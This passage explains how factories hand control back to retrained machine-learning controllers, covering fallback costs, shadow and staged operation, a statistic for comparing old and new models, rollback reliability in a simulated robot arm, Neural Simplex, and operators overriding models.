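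Long use of the fallback can delay the model's return. The chiller rules repeated many of the same settings, so the historical data contained little evidence of what other settings would do. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on these data often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the other readings alone. Data from the learned controller were more varied but arrived at only about 300 samples a day. A plant can reduce this problem by making small, safe changes to its setpoints while the fallback runs.

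Operators also get tired and may miss more checks. Suppose the updated recipe requires an operator to measure the pipe and correct the line speed every 15 minutes. That is 5,760 checks in 60 days of round-the-clock production. If operators miss one check in 1,000, they miss about six, but if fatigue raises the rate to one in 100, they miss about 58. A fallback that depends on constant attention therefore needs extra staff or an automatic thickness control to run for weeks.

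Finally, every expensive day on the fallback increases the pressure to bring the model back too early. At €121 a day, skipping five days of tests saves the busy plant €605. At Liveline, 22% of retrained models fail their tests. If a faulty model would cause €3,000 of scrap before anyone noticed, the expected loss from skipping the tests is

0.22 × €3,000 = €660

so testing is only just worthwhile on cost alone. If the profit per kilogram doubled, the five days would cost €1,085, and skipping the tests would look profitable even though the model would be no safer. With model predictive control as the fallback, waiting would cost €640 at the higher profit, and testing would still be worthwhile. A better fallback can therefore improve safety indirectly, by making it cheaper to wait for the tests.

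## Returning control to a retrained model

A retrained model that has passed its tests has still never run the machine, so engineers return control to it in stages. Each stage exposes the model to something the earlier stages left out.

| Stage | What runs the machine | What engineers can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on recorded data | Nothing, since the data are old | Whether known errors have returned | The results of settings that nobody used |
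| Shadow operation | The fallback | How the model handles today's material, sensors and timing | How the plant would respond to the model's commands |
| Control of a limited part | The model within limits, otherwise the fallback | How the plant responds to modest commands | Rare events and behaviour outside the limits |
| Full control | The model | Performance across the whole operating domain | Whether the model will cope with the next change |

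From the third stage on, the plant must also be ready to take control away from the model again.

### Replay and shadow operation

Replaying recorded data works well for testing an inspection model, because the model's decision does not affect whether a weld was good. It is a weaker test for a model that chooses setpoints. Suppose a recording shows a barrel at 200 °C and a pipe wall of 3.2 mm, and the new model would have chosen 196 °C. Nobody measured the wall at 196 °C. A process model can estimate the thickness, but a control model trained on that same process model may have learned to exploit its errors.

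In shadow operation, the new model receives live readings and proposes commands, but only the fallback's commands reach the machine. This can reveal problems that recordings miss, such as a late calculation or a reading that arrives in the wrong format. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested new versions of a simulated robot arm's skills in isolation and then in shadow operation. The isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and shadow operation found the rest. One kind of fault, repeated attempts at the same movement, appeared only in shadow operation.

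Shadow operation cannot show how the plant would respond to the model's actions, however long it lasts. Suppose the pipe wall is slightly too thick, and the model lowers the temperature setpoint by 1 °C every five minutes until the thickness is right. In shadow operation these changes are not applied, so the barrel stays at 200 °C, the wall stays too thick, and the repeated proposals look sensible. If the model were in control, the barrel would take about half an hour to settle after each change. The model would therefore make about six reductions before the first had taken full effect, and the wall would probably end up too thin.

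### From limited to full control

A web company can send a fifth of its requests to a new model, but an extruder's barrel has only one temperature at a time, so engineers have to limit the model's control in other ways.

During a trial, engineers can restrict the range of the retrained model's commands. If the model can move a pipe extruder's barrel temperature by only 2 °C around a correct recipe, the flow changes by at most about 4%. That is within the 5% tolerance for good products, so even the model's worst choice makes usable pipe. But if the model always chooses the lowest permitted temperature, the trial can't show whether the lower temperature it would have chosen without the limit is better or worse.

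Engineers can also let the model control one production line out of ten. This limits the scrap, but that line may have a newer die than the others, which could skew the comparison. Alternating between the model and the fallback on the same line allows a fairer comparison. The plant then needs bumpless transfer and a minimum dwell time so that switching doesn't disturb the process.

Giving a retrained model full control exposes it to rare conditions and to effects that arise only when many machines use the same model. The Waymo cars that waited at dark traffic lights did little harm individually, but together they blocked streets. A company with hundreds of machines can release the model to 10, then 50, then all of them, pausing at each step long enough for the material or weather to change.

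### Comparing the old and new models

During these stages, somebody has to decide whether the new model is better than the old one. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help with this. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which exactly one model is right:

z = (n₀₁ − n₁₀) / √(n₀₁ + n₁₀)

Here n₀₁ is the number of cases that only the new model gets right, and n₁₀ is the number that only the old model gets right. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be like a fair coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in n tosses averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n, so z is the new model's lead in standard deviations.

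Suppose the models disagree in this way on 62 of 600 parts, with the new model right on 40 and the old model right on 22. Then z is 18/√62, or about 2.3. If the two models were equally good, the new one would do at least this well about 1% of the time.

The framework in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* promotes a new model if z is at least 1, so winning 35 disagreements and losing 27 would be enough. An equally good model passes about 16% of the time, and promoting it does little harm. A slightly worse model, winning 45% of the disagreements, would pass about 5% of the time.

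The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If all 40 wins came from one lot of pellets, they would be closer to a single piece of evidence. The count also gives every error the same weight, so a model could win 40 to 22 even if its 22 errors were the dangerous ones. A model that beats its predecessor may still be too unreliable for its task.

Setpoints are harder to compare because the plant can apply only one model's choice, so engineers never observe the result of the other. They can compare matched periods instead. If the line alternates controllers every four hours, each pair of periods takes eight hours, and collecting 62 pairs in which only one controller kept the pipe within tolerance would take at least three weeks. Engineers would also have to compare the new model with the fallback, because the old model is no longer the alternative.

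### Tests of the retrain, alert or rollback framework

The z comparison is the last step. The framework retrains a model only if a detector has reported drift, at least 70% of the planned training cases have known answers, and the old model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of drift but these conditions are not all met, it alerts a person and keeps the old model.

A retrained model first handles 20% of the cases until 300 of them have known answers. It then handles all cases for another 600 while the framework scores the old model's answers in the background. The framework rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, does worse than always giving the most common answer, or is receiving corrupted data. If none of these happens but z is below 1, the old model also stays.

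Both stages have to wait for correct answers. In the tests, the answers arrived 800 cases late, so the two stages took 3,700 cases in total. On a line that inspects one part a minute, that would take 2.6 days, including 1.1 days of waiting for the answers.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the framework on 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial drift or corruption. The tasks included predicting electricity price movements, flight delays and forest types. Each policy earned one point per correct prediction and lost points for every retraining, alert and rollback.

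The framework did not perform best in every test, contrary to the researchers' expectations. When the score penalized a retraining as heavily as one wrong prediction, simpler policies that retrained on a schedule or at every alarm scored best or tied for best on all 13 streams. Removing the staged release and the ability to roll back improved the framework's score on 11 streams and worsened it on one. The trials had rejected many models that would have helped.

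The framework did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat both simple policies and a model that never changed within a certain range of retraining costs. For the forest data, this meant that one retraining cost as much as 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions. A plant where retraining costs €500 and a wrong prediction wastes €1 of material would be inside that range. The framework also did less unnecessary retraining. On one stream, it retrained twice before the artificial drift began, while the policy that retrained at every alarm did so 17 times.

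The framework's protection against bad data was disappointing. In 22 of 30 runs on a stream with corruption designed to escape the input checks, it rolled back a model after the corruption began, but it still scored about 25,800 points less than retraining at every alarm, over roughly 539,000 cases.

These results show that a cautious release doesn't always help, but they don't transfer directly to machines. A wrong prediction in these streams loses one point and cannot affect the next case, whereas a wrong setpoint can spoil half an hour of production and a wrong robot command can break the arm. Staged release is meant to limit such losses, which an average score hardly reflects. Even so, adding staged release to the policy that retrained at every alarm reduced the worst temporary fall in accuracy on only 6 of the 13 streams.

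One finding from the electricity data does apply to factories. Choosing trial cases in a way that measured accuracy more precisely did not lead to better decisions. Sadeghian and colleagues explain that a few hundred cases may not represent the next 10,000, however precisely one measures accuracy on them. On an extrusion line, it is therefore more useful to continue the trial into the next lot of pellets than to measure more pipe from the current lot.

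### Choosing from many candidates

The framework tests one new model at a time, whereas Liveline's cycle compares several versions and advances the best one. The best of several results is partly luck, so that version needs stronger evidence than a model tested alone.

Suppose ten new models are all exactly as good as the old one, and their results are independent. The probability that at least one of them reaches a z of 1 is

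1 − 0.84¹⁰ = 82%

A single equally good model reaches a z of 2.3 about 1% of the time, but at least one of the ten would reach it about 11% of the time. To keep this probability at 5%, engineers would have to require a z of about 2.6, or 42 wins to 20. Models trained on the same data make similar errors, so the true probabilities for the ten are somewhat lower.

Gu and colleagues require the best candidate model to beat the installed model and to meet fixed limits. The fixed limits help, but each additional candidate makes it more likely that one will beat the installed model by luck. Each retraining after a failed test also adds another chance to pass by luck. A simple remedy is to choose the best candidate using one set of production runs, then test it once on runs that were not used to choose it.

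### Readiness to revert

Taking control back from a new version can also fail. In the robot experiment, Qin and colleagues activated new versions of the arm's skills and then disturbed the simulation with sensor noise, slower actuators, changed object positions or all three together. When monitoring detected a problem, the software tried to roll back to the previous version. A rollback counted as successful if it returned the robot to a safe, operational state.

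This happened in 191 of 240 attempts (79.6%). The 49 attempts that did not restore such a state were spread almost evenly over the four kinds of disturbance. Success rates ranged from 78% to 82%, so no single kind explains the failures.

Other results in the paper suggest that two safeguards affect the success rate. Before activating a new version, the software normally checks whether the system could recover if that version failed. The estimated success rate fell to 58% without this check and to 52% without monitoring after activation. These estimates come mostly from recorded runs rather than a repeat of the whole experiment.

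An upgrade can make recovery harder. In one example, a new grasping skill uses 40% more force and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. Every grasp stays within the force limit and more of them succeed, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check. Engineers therefore have to test the rollback procedure whenever they change the model, even if the old version is still stored and unchanged.

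Rollback is probably harder on a real arm than in the simulation, which can reset the arm instantly. A real arm may be pressing a part into a fixture when the switch happens, and it has to get out of that position first.

The staged process as a whole improved safety in this experiment. After six rounds of upgrades, 60% of activations led to unsafe behaviour when every new version went straight into use, and none did with staged release. Task success was 72.9% with immediate use and 67.4% with staged release, a difference that could be due to chance. But the researchers had deliberately made 24 of the 42 candidates faulty, so bad upgrades were far more common than they would be in most factories.

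A rollback that works four times out of five is not enough protection by itself. If one release in 20 needs a rollback and a fifth of those fail, one release in 100 leaves the machine without a working controller, which is about one a year for a company that updates ten lines every month. The company needs a second fallback, such as a stop or a PID controller that keeps running in parallel, as at Liveline. After drift, the PID controller may be a better choice than a rollback, because a rollback restores the model that had become outdated.

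After a rollback, the plant must also decide when to retrain again. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish between rollbacks caused by corrupted data and those caused by a poor model. After corrupted data, their framework allows retraining once the inputs have been clean for a while. After a poor model, it waits for a fixed period unless accuracy falls severely. In a test built to show the difference, real drift followed soon after a period of corruption. In all 30 runs, the framework was ready to retrain when the drift arrived, while a version with one fixed waiting period was still locked out. The framework's accuracy was 67%, compared with 62% for the other version.

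### Neural Simplex

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) presents an early design that both retrains a neural network and returns control to it. In earlier Simplex designs, the verified controller usually kept control once it had taken over. Neural Simplex adds a module that retrains the network while the verified controller runs the machine. The network learns to avoid commands that could lead to an unrecoverable state. The switching rule returns control to the network when this is safe, and takes control away again if the network proposes another such command. The researchers demonstrated the design in simulations, including those of an artificial pancreas and a rover moving among obstacles.

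The network can resume control quickly because safety doesn't depend on successful retraining. If the network has learned nothing, the verified controller takes over again. This works only while the recoverable region remains correct. If worn brakes double a rover's stopping distance, the old region includes states from which the verified controller can no longer stop in time.

Retraining of this kind also corrects only the errors that trigger the switch. A network that makes pipe 10% too thick never approaches an unsafe state, so it would keep control and would not be retrained to fix the error.

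Later designs often develop only part of this idea. Nesti and colleagues built a pendulum that returns control to its network automatically but does not retrain it. Chekan and colleagues' switching algorithm is closer to Neural Simplex because it learns while a fallback runs.

### When operators take control back

Operators may still override a model that has passed every technical test, as they did with a reported 23% of the models installed in Liveline's trial without the penalty for unusual setpoints. That is three or four models in a sample of 15, so the true share could be anywhere between about 4% and 55%.

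Gu and colleagues conclude that a better model is useless if operators don't trust it. The operators may have overridden the model because they knew something the tests missed. They might have known that a cooler barrel overloads an old motor, or that a certain pipe cracks when workers cut it the next day. Neither problem would show up in measurements of wall thickness, and in that case a penalty for unusual setpoints would prevent damage.

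But the operators may also have rejected better control because it was unfamiliar. In that case, the penalty makes the models imitate old habits. The penalty is large enough to matter, because a deviation of 0.2 on the score's scale cancels an improvement of 0.5 in Cpk. Liveline also set the weights to match what operators at one plant had accepted, so a high score partly measures acceptance rather than quality.

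The trial can't show which explanation is right, because after an override engineers can measure only the result of the operator's setpoint. They could learn more by asking the operator for a reason with every override. If the reason is motor load, engineers can add a limit on motor load to the tests. If the operator has no specific objection, engineers can try the disputed setpoint for a few hours within safe limits, with the operator present, and measure the pipe.
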